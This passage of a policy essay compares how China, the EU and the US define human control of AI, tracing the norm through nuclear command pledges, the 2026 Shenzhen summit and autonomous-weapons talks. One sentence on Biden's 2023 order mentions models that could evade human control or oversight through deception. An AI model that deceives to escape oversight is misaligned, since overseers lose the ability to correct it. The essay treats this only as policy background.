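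A belief in state responsibility explains this pattern fairly well. In the 2017 plan, companies lead on products while the government handles security, market regulation and ethical rules. Under the plan, AI would also detect "group cognition and psychological changes" to maintain social stability, which makes it a means of control as well as something to be controlled. Audit trails and off switches help a government supervise companies, whereas an independent complaints body would supervise the government. But convenience would predict the same cuts, and the documents give no way to distinguish the two explanations.

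### The EU: dignity and the three loops

The EU's language on human control comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people from companies, universities and civil society whom the European Commission appointed in 2018. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) set seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". Agency means that people affected by a system should be able to make informed choices and avoid purely automated decisions on serious matters, while oversight is the responsibility of whoever runs the system.

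The group described three forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, which the group thought was often impossible or undesirable. With a human on the loop, a person intervenes during design and monitors the system while it runs. A human in command considers the system's wider effects and decides whether and when to use it. Engineers and armed forces already used "loop" terms. "Human in command" can be traced to a 2017 opinion in which the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, called for this approach. The opinion's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, later joined the expert group.

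The group based all this on fundamental rights and tied "human-centric" to human dignity. The belief in dignity is much older than the norm it explains, as a prior must be. Dignity is the subject of the first article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000, and EU data-protection law has restricted purely automated decisions since 1995. The belief also helps explain why Europeans put the affected person first. An automated loan refusal can offend someone's dignity even if the software works perfectly and the bank could switch it off at once. Article 14 of the AI Act later turned the oversight half of the phrase into law.

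The European guidelines don't rule out AI that people can't control, and bargaining is a more likely reason for this than dignity or any other European belief. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that he had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They included lethal autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. According to Metzinger, industry representatives insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the published guidelines refer only to "critical concerns". So some of the group wanted a norm of controllability with a clear definition of what would violate it.

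### The United States: innovation and the chain of command

American official language changed with the president. Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), has the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It defined such models partly by the danger that they could evade "human control or oversight" through deception, which is the controllability problem.

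Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. His administration's strategy of that July, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". But the strategy also recommends a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability, "AI control systems" and robustness. The reason it gives is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. Biden treated the risk of losing control as a reason to monitor developers, while Trump's officials treat control as something the armed forces need before they can use AI more.

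The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which uses the phrase "steerable, and controllable", defines controllability as the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". None of the four Chinese texts defines it as clearly. In the US, commanders, directors and agency heads are accountable for how their organisations use AI, along a chain that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as running "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter". The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this puts accountability inside the military hierarchy rather than with an outside regulator. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai contrasts the memorandum with Biden's approach, which relied more on civilian testing bodies and international norms. On weapons, American officials have preferred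 the word "judgment" to "control". The Pentagon's directive, as quoted by First Amendment Watch, asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system on which American forces depend. Trump also wants a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". Chinese banks received a similar instruction in 2014. In both cases the state wants control over its suppliers. This can weaken control over the machine itself, as in the earlier case of a model that its maker can switch off only when the state orders it.

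American speeches also use "control" to mean international governance of AI, which US officials oppose. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that year that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that governance "must be local". He also urged other countries to build AI infrastructure with American technology, inside their own borders and "under your control". This is close to *zizhu kekong*, except that the technology would come from the United States.

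Trump took the same line at the General Assembly in September 2026, where he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said that the Department of Justice would watch it closely (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He had already called the existential threat a "hoax" and said that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). But a State Department official said that some cooperation remains possible (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

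These positions rest on three beliefs: that innovation comes first, that responsibility follows the chain of command, and that international regulators are a threat. The first is explicit in the June 2026 Federal Register order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation". On the third, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions fears that global bodies would slow innovation, hinder the spread of American values and come under Chinese influence.

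All three are older than the AI debate. The first principle of Bill Clinton's 1997 framework for electronic commerce was that the private sector should lead. The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Barack Obama's negotiators refused to sign a revised UN telecommunications treaty in 2012 because they thought it would invite governments to regulate the internet.

But the same beliefs were available to Biden, who imposed reporting duties on developers and took his vocabulary to the UN. A change of government easily explains a reversal within fifteen months, while national traditions change too slowly to explain it. The localization test is weak when it treats a country as having one set of beliefs. The American priors better explain what the two presidents had in common, including keeping military AI under their own command.

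On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new term takes over the existing legal definition of AI, and that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Kratsios was given 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, the kind for which human control is most in doubt, but the federal term also covers software as simple as a spam filter. An American promise to keep super intelligence under human control could therefore be extremely ambitious or require almost nothing, depending on which meaning is intended.

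### Did the idea travel?

*The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) reviews four explanations of how policies spread between countries, which roughly match the first four in the table. The fifth is that several governments came up with the same idea independently because they had the same problem.

| Mechanism | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
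| Coercion | A stronger state or organisation makes adoption a condition of aid, trade or something else | A recorded threat or condition, and retreat once the pressure ends |
| Competition | A government adopts a policy so as not to lose business or prestige to a rival | Dates that closely follow the rival's move, and officials who mention the rival |
| Learning | Officials study how a policy worked elsewhere and change their minds | Citations of foreign results, and changes to whatever failed abroad |
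| Emulation | Officials copy respected states without much interest in results | Borrowed or translated wording, including parts with no local use |
| Parallel invention | Governments reach the idea separately | Local texts older than any contact, different terms, no shared authors |

China's cabinet wrote "controllable" into AI policy 21 months before the EU guidelines and six years before Biden's order, so neither text can be the source of the Chinese wording. Xi's initiative and Biden's order came twelve days apart in October 2023, just before the first AI safety summit, in Britain. Neither is likely to have been a response to the other at such short notice. The two governments may still have been competing for prestige, since each could bring its own plan to the summit.

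Translated terms are easier to trace. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" went from Biden's order into the title of a General Assembly resolution that American diplomats drafted and China co-sponsored in March 2024. The UN's Chinese version of the title uses *anquan*, *kekao* and a phrase meaning "worthy of trust". The first two terms also open the 2017 plan's list of adjectives, in the same order, but the resolution has "trustworthy" where the plan has "controllable". UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still using the English phrase in September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked the order, according to Axios.

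The EU's wording has also spread. In the first version of its AI principles, in 2019, the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, called for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination". When its members revised the text in 2024, they changed this to "human agency and oversight". The OECD's principles had already reached China through the G20, whose leaders, including Xi and Trump, endorsed a "human-centered approach to AI" and a set of principles in June 2019. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) quotes their declaration, which openly credits the OECD.

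Some drafters worked on both Chinese and international texts. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, belonged to the committee behind the 2019 and 2021 Chinese texts and to the expert group that drafted UNESCO's global recommendation on AI ethics, adopted in November 2021. He had also built a database for comparing AI principles from around the world, so the Chinese committee evidently had access to the foreign lists. This makes learning or emulation a plausible source of the newer part of China's concept of human control, though only the drafts and minutes could show which.

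The oddest borrowing is in Trump's 2026 memorandum, which defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A 2022 vocabulary from two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, has almost the same wording, and its definition of robustness is also very close to the memorandum's. American officials probably took both definitions from a risk framework that quotes them, published by NIST, the US standards agency. The administration rejects global governance of AI, yet it defines two of its four requirements in the language of global bodies to which China also belongs. None of the mechanisms in the table fits this case well, since officials needed definitions and used ones that were already available.

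There is little sign of coercion in how the norm of human control spread, since China, the EU and the US can't dictate one another's official language. The idea that someone should be able to stop a machine probably arose separately in several places, because anyone who runs dangerous equipment wants an off switch. The more recent wording spread largely through the OECD, the UN and standards bodies.

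### What counting documents can show

Researchers have tried to measure agreement on AI by counting the themes in documents. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) coded 84 sets of guidelines by hand and found no principle that appeared in all of them. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Freedom and autonomy, the principle closest to human control, appeared in 34, and dignity in 13. Guidelines that shared a principle still differed on what it meant and whom it applied to. Most of the sample came from rich countries, and the search missed texts available only in Chinese because it was limited to languages the researchers could read.

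*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) examined 36 prominent documents, including several from China. A theme it called "human control of technology" appeared in 69 percent of them, while fairness appeared in all of them. The theme combined human review of automated decisions, the right to opt out of them, and general demands that people stay in control, so a document about refused loans and another about runaway machines could both count towards it. Fjeld and colleagues chose the documents for variety and influence, so the percentage doesn't describe AI documents in general. The study also predates the current generation of AI systems and nearly all the diplomacy about them.

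The more recent study by Turobov and colleagues is much larger, covering 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024: 72 from the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. A large language model did the first round of coding, and the researchers then checked quotations and developed the themes by hand. They found that the ten themes all four organisations prioritise include digital transformation, gender equality, education and climate policy, but not human control.

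These organisations may care about human control even though the study doesn't list it as a theme. The researchers quote a 2022 APEC publication that calls for AI use to remain "human-centric" and for policymakers to think carefully about AI-assisted decisions. They discuss this under transparency, but a different set of labels might have produced a human control theme from the same pages. The study also can't show whether the great powers agree. China and the United States belong to both APEC and the G20, but the study includes no national texts from either country and none from the EU's own institutions.

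Turobov and colleagues argue that the wording of rules matters less than their function, since different tools can serve the same purpose. Their evidence for shared outcomes consists of official texts, so it shows at most that the four organisations promise similar things. The language of human control presents the opposite problem, because the same word serves different purposes. "Controllable" can refer to a domestic chip, a stop button or a contract that prevents a vendor from shutting the system down, so counting uses of the word would make the three governments appear to agree.

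Researchers who count documents also treat them as more or less independent, and these are not. The G20 took its 2019 principles from the OECD, so a researcher who includes both counts the same text twice. Trump's renaming order will cause an undercount, because a search for "artificial intelligence" will find fewer American federal documents after September 2026, whatever happens to American policy.

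How governments respond to the same proposal is better evidence of their positions than how they describe their aims. Before the General Assembly met in September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries warned that advanced AI could outpace the ability to control it and called for binding safety measures. Roytburg reports that neither the United States nor China supported the call. They responded alike even though China usually holds, according to CSIS, that international bodies should build inclusive governance by consensus, which is nearly the opposite of the American position.

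## Human decisions over nuclear weapons and major military operations

Neither the United States nor China supported the September 2026 call for binding safety measures, but almost two years earlier they had agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise in 2022. The agreement with China is shorter and omits the parts of the 2022 promise that cover most of what AI is likely to do in a nuclear crisis.

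### The promises of 2022

Britain was the first to commit, promising in its defence AI strategy of June 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. That summer Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon repeated this commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review in October and extended it to decisions to stop using them.

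The words "informing" and "executing" make this promise broad. A president considering a nuclear strike depends on satellites and radars to detect an attack, staff to judge whether the warning is real, and officers to pass on and carry out the order. Under the joint paper, humans must be involved in any of these steps that is critical. But the promise doesn't exclude AI from any of them, and each government decides for itself which actions are critical.

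This required little change from the three governments, since none had announced a plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. American commanders mostly wanted AI for the steps before a launch decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve leaders' decisions but must never make them.

The 2022 texts began to turn the habit of leaving launch decisions to humans into a norm. The joint paper presented it as responsible practice for nuclear-weapon states in general, which implied that Russia and China should follow it too. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited both countries to make the same declaration. By then the United States was what Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm entrepreneur.

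### A clause that disappeared

American diplomats had already tried to get more states to make the promise. In February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which mostly concerns other military systems. The first version repeated the joint paper's sentence almost word for word but addressed it to all states. The version that governments endorsed in November 2023 omitted the sentence.

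The most likely reason is that the clause didn't suit the many governments the State Department wanted to endorse the declaration. Nearly all of them had no nuclear weapons, so the promise would not have applied to them. Some also want a complete ban on nuclear weapons, and may have disliked endorsing a sentence that treats using them as a legitimate choice for a state. China and Russia, whose promises would have mattered most, did not endorse the declaration anyway.

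Washington's other actions count against the more suspicious reading that it dropped the clause to keep its options open. The Nuclear Posture Review stayed in place, and Dean invited China and Russia six months after the clause disappeared. In December 2024, Congress also made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. A researcher who followed the norm only through the declaration would have wrongly recorded an American retreat in 2023.

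### What Biden and Xi agreed

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout that Lonergan quotes. China's summary included the same commitment. Both governments also said they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, a principle that imposes no specific duty.

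The nuclear sentence is closer to a norm because it makes clear who has to do what. China also had its own reasons to accept it. Lonergan cites a Chinese position paper from 2021, a year before the Western promises. The paper warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and upset the strategic balance. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and the Communist Party has insisted on commanding the army since long before AI became a concern. A leader committed to Party command would not want to share the launch decision with software.

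But the same beliefs don't explain why the words about informing and executing are missing. A party that wants full command of its army should also want humans to control how its orders are carried out. Secrecy is a better explanation, since China discloses little about its nuclear command system and a longer text might have led to questions about it. American negotiators may also have proposed the short form because they thought Beijing would accept nothing else. Either way, the omission looks more like a result of bargaining than of localization.

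The table compares the two wordings at each step where AI might play a part.

| Step | What AI might do | Joint paper, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Judge whether radar and satellite signals show a real attack | Covered if critical | Not covered |
| Advice | Rank targets and predict the enemy's response | Covered if critical | Not covered |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Covered | Covered |
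| Execution | Transmit the order and assign weapons to targets | Covered if critical | Not mentioned |
| Delegation | Trigger a transfer of launch authority to lower-ranking officers | Unclear | Unclear |

The most serious omission from the 2024 wording is probably early-warning systems. In September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. If he had passed the alarm on as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have decided for themselves whether to retaliate. That would have satisfied the 2024 wording, even though they would have been acting on a machine's mistake.

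Targeting advice raises a similar problem. An American president might have only a few minutes to respond to a missile attack, too little time to check how a system arrived at its estimates. If all three options it presents are strikes, the president still makes the final decision, but the software has already greatly narrowed the choice. Lonergan also sees potential for instability as AI enters military decision-making, even if neither country fully delegates the use of nuclear weapons to machines.

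Delegation is harder to classify. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system often known in the West as Dead Hand. By most accounts, leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, launch authority passed to a few officers in a bunker. A launch still required one of them to act, which was a human decision of a sort. But the machine determined when those officers received the authority, and they would have known little beyond what it showed them. The sentence from Lima leaves open whether an AI version of Perimeter would be acceptable.

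The short wording is defensible because relations were bad enough that a longer text might have failed. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the two countries last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In those circumstances, one sentence on which both governments published matching accounts was a real gain. The sentence also covers the breach that almost everyone regards as the worst.

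### Why a state might vote against its own norm

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the network that carries warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. Biden and Xi had left out this larger part of the problem. The Assembly warned that AI could weaken human control and leave less time for decisions, and it called for human control and oversight of these systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons.

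About 115 states voted in favour in the Assembly's disarmament committee, fewer than ten voted against, and more than 40 abstained. The United States and Russia, which together own most of the world's nuclear weapons, both voted against. The American vote fits Washington's general objection to controlling AI through the UN. But three years earlier, the United States had promised human control of nuclear decisions and urged other states to do the same.

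The vote isn't necessarily hypocritical, because governments vote on everything in a resolution, including its scope, its forum and what it implies about the future. The American promise to China concerned one decision, while the resolution dealt with a whole network. A government modernising its warning systems could fear that critics would later cite the resolution against harmless uses of AI, such as software that filters noise out of radar data.

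The forum also matters, because in the General Assembly more than 180 states without nuclear weapons can outvote the nine that have them. A nuclear power may be willing to make a promise to another nuclear power, which can offer something in return, but unwilling to accept the same promise as an instruction from states that have nothing to trade. The reference to eliminating nuclear weapons is another obstacle for governments that see their arsenals as essential to their security. Others may want to avoid discussing how their command systems work, because an enemy could use the details.

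A government that sincerely holds the norm could give all of these reasons, but they would also be convenient for one that wants to keep the option of automation. Researchers can't tell the two apart from a "no" vote alone, so they have to look at what else the government has said about its own forces. The United States has a published policy and a statement from Congress. Russia has joined neither the 2022 promise nor the 2024 one, so its vote is harder to excuse in the same way.

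The votes in favour are also weak evidence that the nuclear states intend to follow the rule, since most came from states that have no nuclear weapons. Those states may still care a great deal about the outcome, because a nuclear war would kill their citizens too.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

The next agreement extended the idea of human control beyond nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting of the year after May and September. In a CNBC interview the next day, Bessent counted their understanding on military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

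Besides the phrases about "any" military decisions and launching a "major" operation, AsiaOne also quotes him as saying that super intelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This is arguably the strictest of the three statements. If the agreement covers only the launch of an operation, a general could start a campaign and let AI choose the targets for the next month. A ban on autonomous action would seem to rule that out. The news report also says the agreement includes "other safeguards" but doesn't describe them.

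The Chinese account is quite different and does not mention armed forces or military operations. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". As in September, this is Xi's own proposal. Xinhua reports elsewhere in the same readout that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for relations between the countries, so the agency does identify joint commitments when Beijing wants to announce them.

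Bessent may still be right, since readouts are selective and Xi may well have agreed to something in the room that his officials preferred not to publish. But the two accounts describe different norms. Bessent's is about who decides to use force, and Xi's is closer to controllability, so a Chinese official could accept every word of the Xinhua text and still deny that China had promised anything about military operations.

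In Lima the two governments had published the same narrow commitment. Bessent described a much broader one, but the Chinese readout does not confirm it. He is also the Treasury secretary and was speaking in an interview, where people choose their words less carefully than in a negotiated text, so the differences between his three versions are a weak basis for conclusions.

Even careful drafters would have to decide what counts as a "major" military operation. Planners can rank an operation in advance by the number of troops or weapons, but its consequences are often clear only afterwards. If an AI system on a Chinese or American ship fired one missile at a patrol boat in the Taiwan Strait, that small strike could start a war between nuclear powers. A cyberattack that shuts down a city's electricity might use no troops at all. A definition based on size would therefore leave out some of the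 most dangerous cases, but commanders can't always know whether a definition based on consequences applies.

"Involved" doesn't specify when a human must take part or how much control they must have. A commander might approve a plan on Monday that lets software start the operation on Friday if certain conditions are met. A human would have been involved, even though nobody may have looked at the situation on Friday. Perimeter worked on a similar principle: leaders gave permission early, and sensors determined whether the remaining conditions were met. For a nuclear launch, the Lima wording at least refers to "control over the decision", which is harder to satisfy with approval given well in advance.

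The nuclear norm was absent from the day's other text. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting, and Xinhua published their full statement in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last of its four points, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. None of the points concerns AI, so the United States and China passed up a chance to include their 2024 commitment in a joint nuclear statement with Russia.

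The omission may not mean much, because the declaration is short and commits the three countries to very little. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said that it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that the promised dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. If the dialogue happens, it could still become a place to raise AI in nuclear command with Russia.

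On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI. *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026) places the remarks in his address to APEC leaders, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) attributes his position to a fear that regulation would hamper innovation. This position fits the American vote at the UN fairly well, though it may look inconsistent with an agreement to restrain military AI. Trump was willing to reach an understanding directly with Xi, which he could interpret for himself, but he opposed rules that other governments or an international body might interpret for him.

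### Has the norm cascaded?

Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, the United States, Britain, France and China have each made one of the commitments described here. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have made none. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest a third of states as a rough minimum for a tipping point, but they had the whole international community in mind, so the threshold isn't informative for a group of nine. Four states exceed it, but three are enough to meet it, and the Western allies reached that number on the day they submitted their joint paper.

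Which states adopt the norm matters more than how many do. The United States and China are critical states by any definition, and China's agreement is the norm's biggest success because China is a rival of the states that first promoted it. Russia is just as critical but has not adopted the norm.

Without Russia, the norm still protects fairly well against accidents but much less well against a race for speed. Each country that keeps a human in charge reduces the risk that a faulty system will launch its own weapons by mistake, whatever other countries do. In this respect the norm resembles the landmine ban. But if Russia let machines respond to an attack within seconds, American and Chinese planners would feel pressure to speed up their own systems, and the human decision might become a formality.

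Some demand came from within the United States, where members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill in April 2023 to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. No comparable public campaign preceded China's agreement, which followed an open American request and a meeting between presidents. That fits socialization by other states, but it fits self-interest equally well, since the United States asked Xi only to keep a power he already had.

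Human control of the launch decision spread between rivals partly because no country had to give up a weapon for it. A promise to cut arsenals is harder to make. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that China replied by asking whether he would cut 2,000 of his own. He called this "a hard thing", according to the Arms Control Association.

The last part of the cascade test is how states justify a breach. It can't be applied here, because no government is known to have let an AI system decide on nuclear use, and no state has accused another of doing so. This might mean that everyone observes the norm, that nobody has yet had a reason to break it, or that a breach would stay secret. Jurkovich's preferred evidence, the way others react to a violator, doesn't exist for this norm.

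Verification would help but is unusually difficult. Inspectors under earlier arms control treaties could count missiles and warheads, though New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026, as Croucher notes. Software is harder to inspect, because no nuclear state would willingly show a rival the code of its command system, and engineers could change the code after the inspectors left. Inspectors who saw a human operator in the room would still learn little about how much that person decides.

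Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won. The leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers repeated the statement on 3 January 2022, and Croucher observes that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began to hint that it might use nuclear weapons. The statement may still have some influence on how leaders think, but repeating it over four decades hasn't given anyone a way to tell whether a government is acting on it.

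The norm about major military operations is at a much earlier stage than the one about nuclear weapons. Dozens of armed forces could break it. Two presidents have reportedly accepted it, but only one side has described it as covering major military operations. A published Chinese text that mentions military operations would be a considerable advance, even if "major" remained undefined.

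## Human control over autonomous weapons

The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting does not cover a lone drone that finds and kills one soldier. Campaigners have worked on such weapons since 2013. They have a well-known slogan, a UN forum and the votes of about 160 governments, but they failed to get treaty negotiations started in November 2026.

### A phrase from a small organisation

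Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in November 2012. The following April, Article 36, a small British organisation, recast the ban as a positive demand for "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. That month, a coalition of like-minded groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London.

The phrase "meaningful human control" helped campaigners avoid a problem of definition. A ban has to define what it prohibits, and engineers can argue indefinitely about when a weapon becomes autonomous, since homing missiles and naval mines already do some things without a person. Article 36 started with the human's role instead. It argued that almost nobody accepts a machine that applies force with no human control, and that a person who presses a fire button whenever a screen prompts them to isn't really in control either. "Meaningful" stands for whatever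 is needed beyond pressing the button. Article 36 thought "effective" or "appropriate" might do as well, because governments would still have to settle what the control consisted of.

The Red Cross was slower to take a position. It concentrated on what it called the critical functions, selecting a target and attacking it, and recommended new binding rules only in May 2021. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that attack people or whose effects users can't predict, and to limit the rest. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, was still calling for a binding instrument in August 2026, as The Irish Times reported in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

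Together, these proposals amount to four requirements. The commander in the earlier example, who sends a drone to hunt for tanks over a marked area for an hour, must know what its software will recognise as a tank and whether the area contains tractors it might mistake for one. The search must be limited in time and area because her knowledge goes out of date, and a road that is empty at noon may be full of refugees by evening. She or someone else must be able to call the drone back. If it hits a school bus, an identifiable person must answer for that. None of this requires her to approve each shot, so meaningful human control is compatible with considerable autonomy, which the "killer robots" slogan tends to obscure.

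### Why the campaign went to the CCW

Campaigners took the idea to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention with five protocols, each on one category of weapon (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). In one protocol, states agreed in 1995 to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, which was the precedent campaigners wanted. The CCW's members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and its delegates know the laws of war. In terms of the norm life cycle, the CCW was an existing organisational platform.

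The drawback of the CCW was that it decides by consensus, which in practice gives each of its 128 parties a veto. Supporters of the landmine ban had already left the CCW for this reason and written their treaty elsewhere. The campaigners of 2013 knew this and still went to the CCW, presumably because they preferred a slow ban that included the countries that build the weapons to one that left them out. Governments held a first informal meeting of experts in 2014 and set up a formal group that began work in 2017. In 2023 they told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which postponed the decision on whether it would be binding.

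### Three official versions

The table compares the positions of the Pentagon, the Chinese government and the EU with the four requirements. The last row shows what each would ban outright.

| | Campaign and Red Cross | Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | China's paper to the CCW (2022) | EU position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of target and setting | Enough to foresee the effects | Training, realistic testing and controls that operators can readily understand | Left to the existing laws of war | Enough to comply with the laws of war |
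| Limits of time and area | Required | The weapon must keep to the time and area that commanders intend | None specified | One possible means of regulation |
| Ability to intervene | Timely intervention and deactivation | The weapon must stop, or ask an operator, if it can't keep to those limits | Humans can suspend an "acceptable" weapon at any time | Humans exert control over the weapons they use |
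| Accountability | An identifiable person answers for the attack | Commanders and operators answer under existing law | Left to the existing laws of war | Humans remain accountable for decisions over life and death |
| Outright ban | Unpredictable weapons, and weapons that target people | None | Weapons with five features at once | Weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war |

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published its report and five months before Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", so the American text isn't really a rewriting of that phrase. The directive's central rule is that weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Officials had known the campaign's phrase for a decade when they revised the directive in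 January 2023, but they kept their own wording.

American diplomats argued in a 2018 paper for the CCW experts that a weapon must above all do what its commander intends, and that more manual control doesn't always help. A missile that steers itself may hit the right vehicle more reliably than one steered by a frightened operator. This is a serious argument, and Article 36 never fully answered it. Its weakness is that a commander can exercise all judgment before launch, and nobody has to be able to intervene afterward. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this when the military need is urgent. The Pentagon thus kept knowledge and accountability, made the limits depend on the commander's intentions, and required only "appropriate" judgment, with no level of control below which a weapon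 would be forbidden. An old belief in the chain of command explains these choices well.

China's paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, has no human control at any point in its task, can't be stopped once it starts, kills regardless of circumstances or targets, and learns on its own until it exceeds what people expected. Most readers think a weapon must meet all five conditions to count as unacceptable, and probably few, if any, generals would want such a weapon. Indiscriminate killing is already illegal by itself.

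China's paper leaves a large gap between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons, and nearly every weapon that worries campaigners falls into it. One example is a cheap drone with fixed software and no radio link that attacks any vehicle in a district. Nobody chose its targets and nobody can recall it, so it isn't acceptable under the paper, which requires acceptable weapons to remain under human control at all times. But it isn't unacceptable either, because that definition covers only weapons that learn. By the standard for this norm in the first section's table, a text that fails to prohibit this drone has gone beyond pruning.

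The vocabulary is familiar, though: acceptable weapons must be "secure, credible, reliable and manageable", and "manageable" is very probably another translation of *kekong*. China did have an older belief that the norm could build on. That belief explains why a stop mechanism matters so much in the paper, but not why the ban is so narrow. A government that expects to build autonomous weapons and would like its rivals to look reluctant has enough reason to keep the ban narrow.

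France, Germany and several other European states set out a two-tier approach in a joint paper in 2022, and the EU has supported it in its statements since. States would ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate all the others. The ban adds less than it seems to, because such weapons are already unlawful. The regulations go further than China or the United States does, since they would put drones without a radio link under international rules.

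The EU's common diplomatic position left out the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people. This is odd if European AI policy rests on a belief in dignity, because the objection to a machine deciding to kill a person is about dignity. The European Parliament and the EU's defence fund are both closer to the campaign's position. The fund's 2021 regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow "meaningful human control" over strikes against humans. The diplomatic position also had to suit member states with large arms industries, so bargaining again seems to explain the omission better than any shared European belief.

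### Communiqués from smaller states

While the experts in Geneva argued, governments with no autonomous weapons wrote their own texts. Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica in February 2023 and issued the Belén Communiqué, which calls for urgent negotiation of a treaty with prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community adopted a declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September. In April 2024, members of the West African bloc ECOWAS agreed on the Freetown Communiqué in Sierra Leone.

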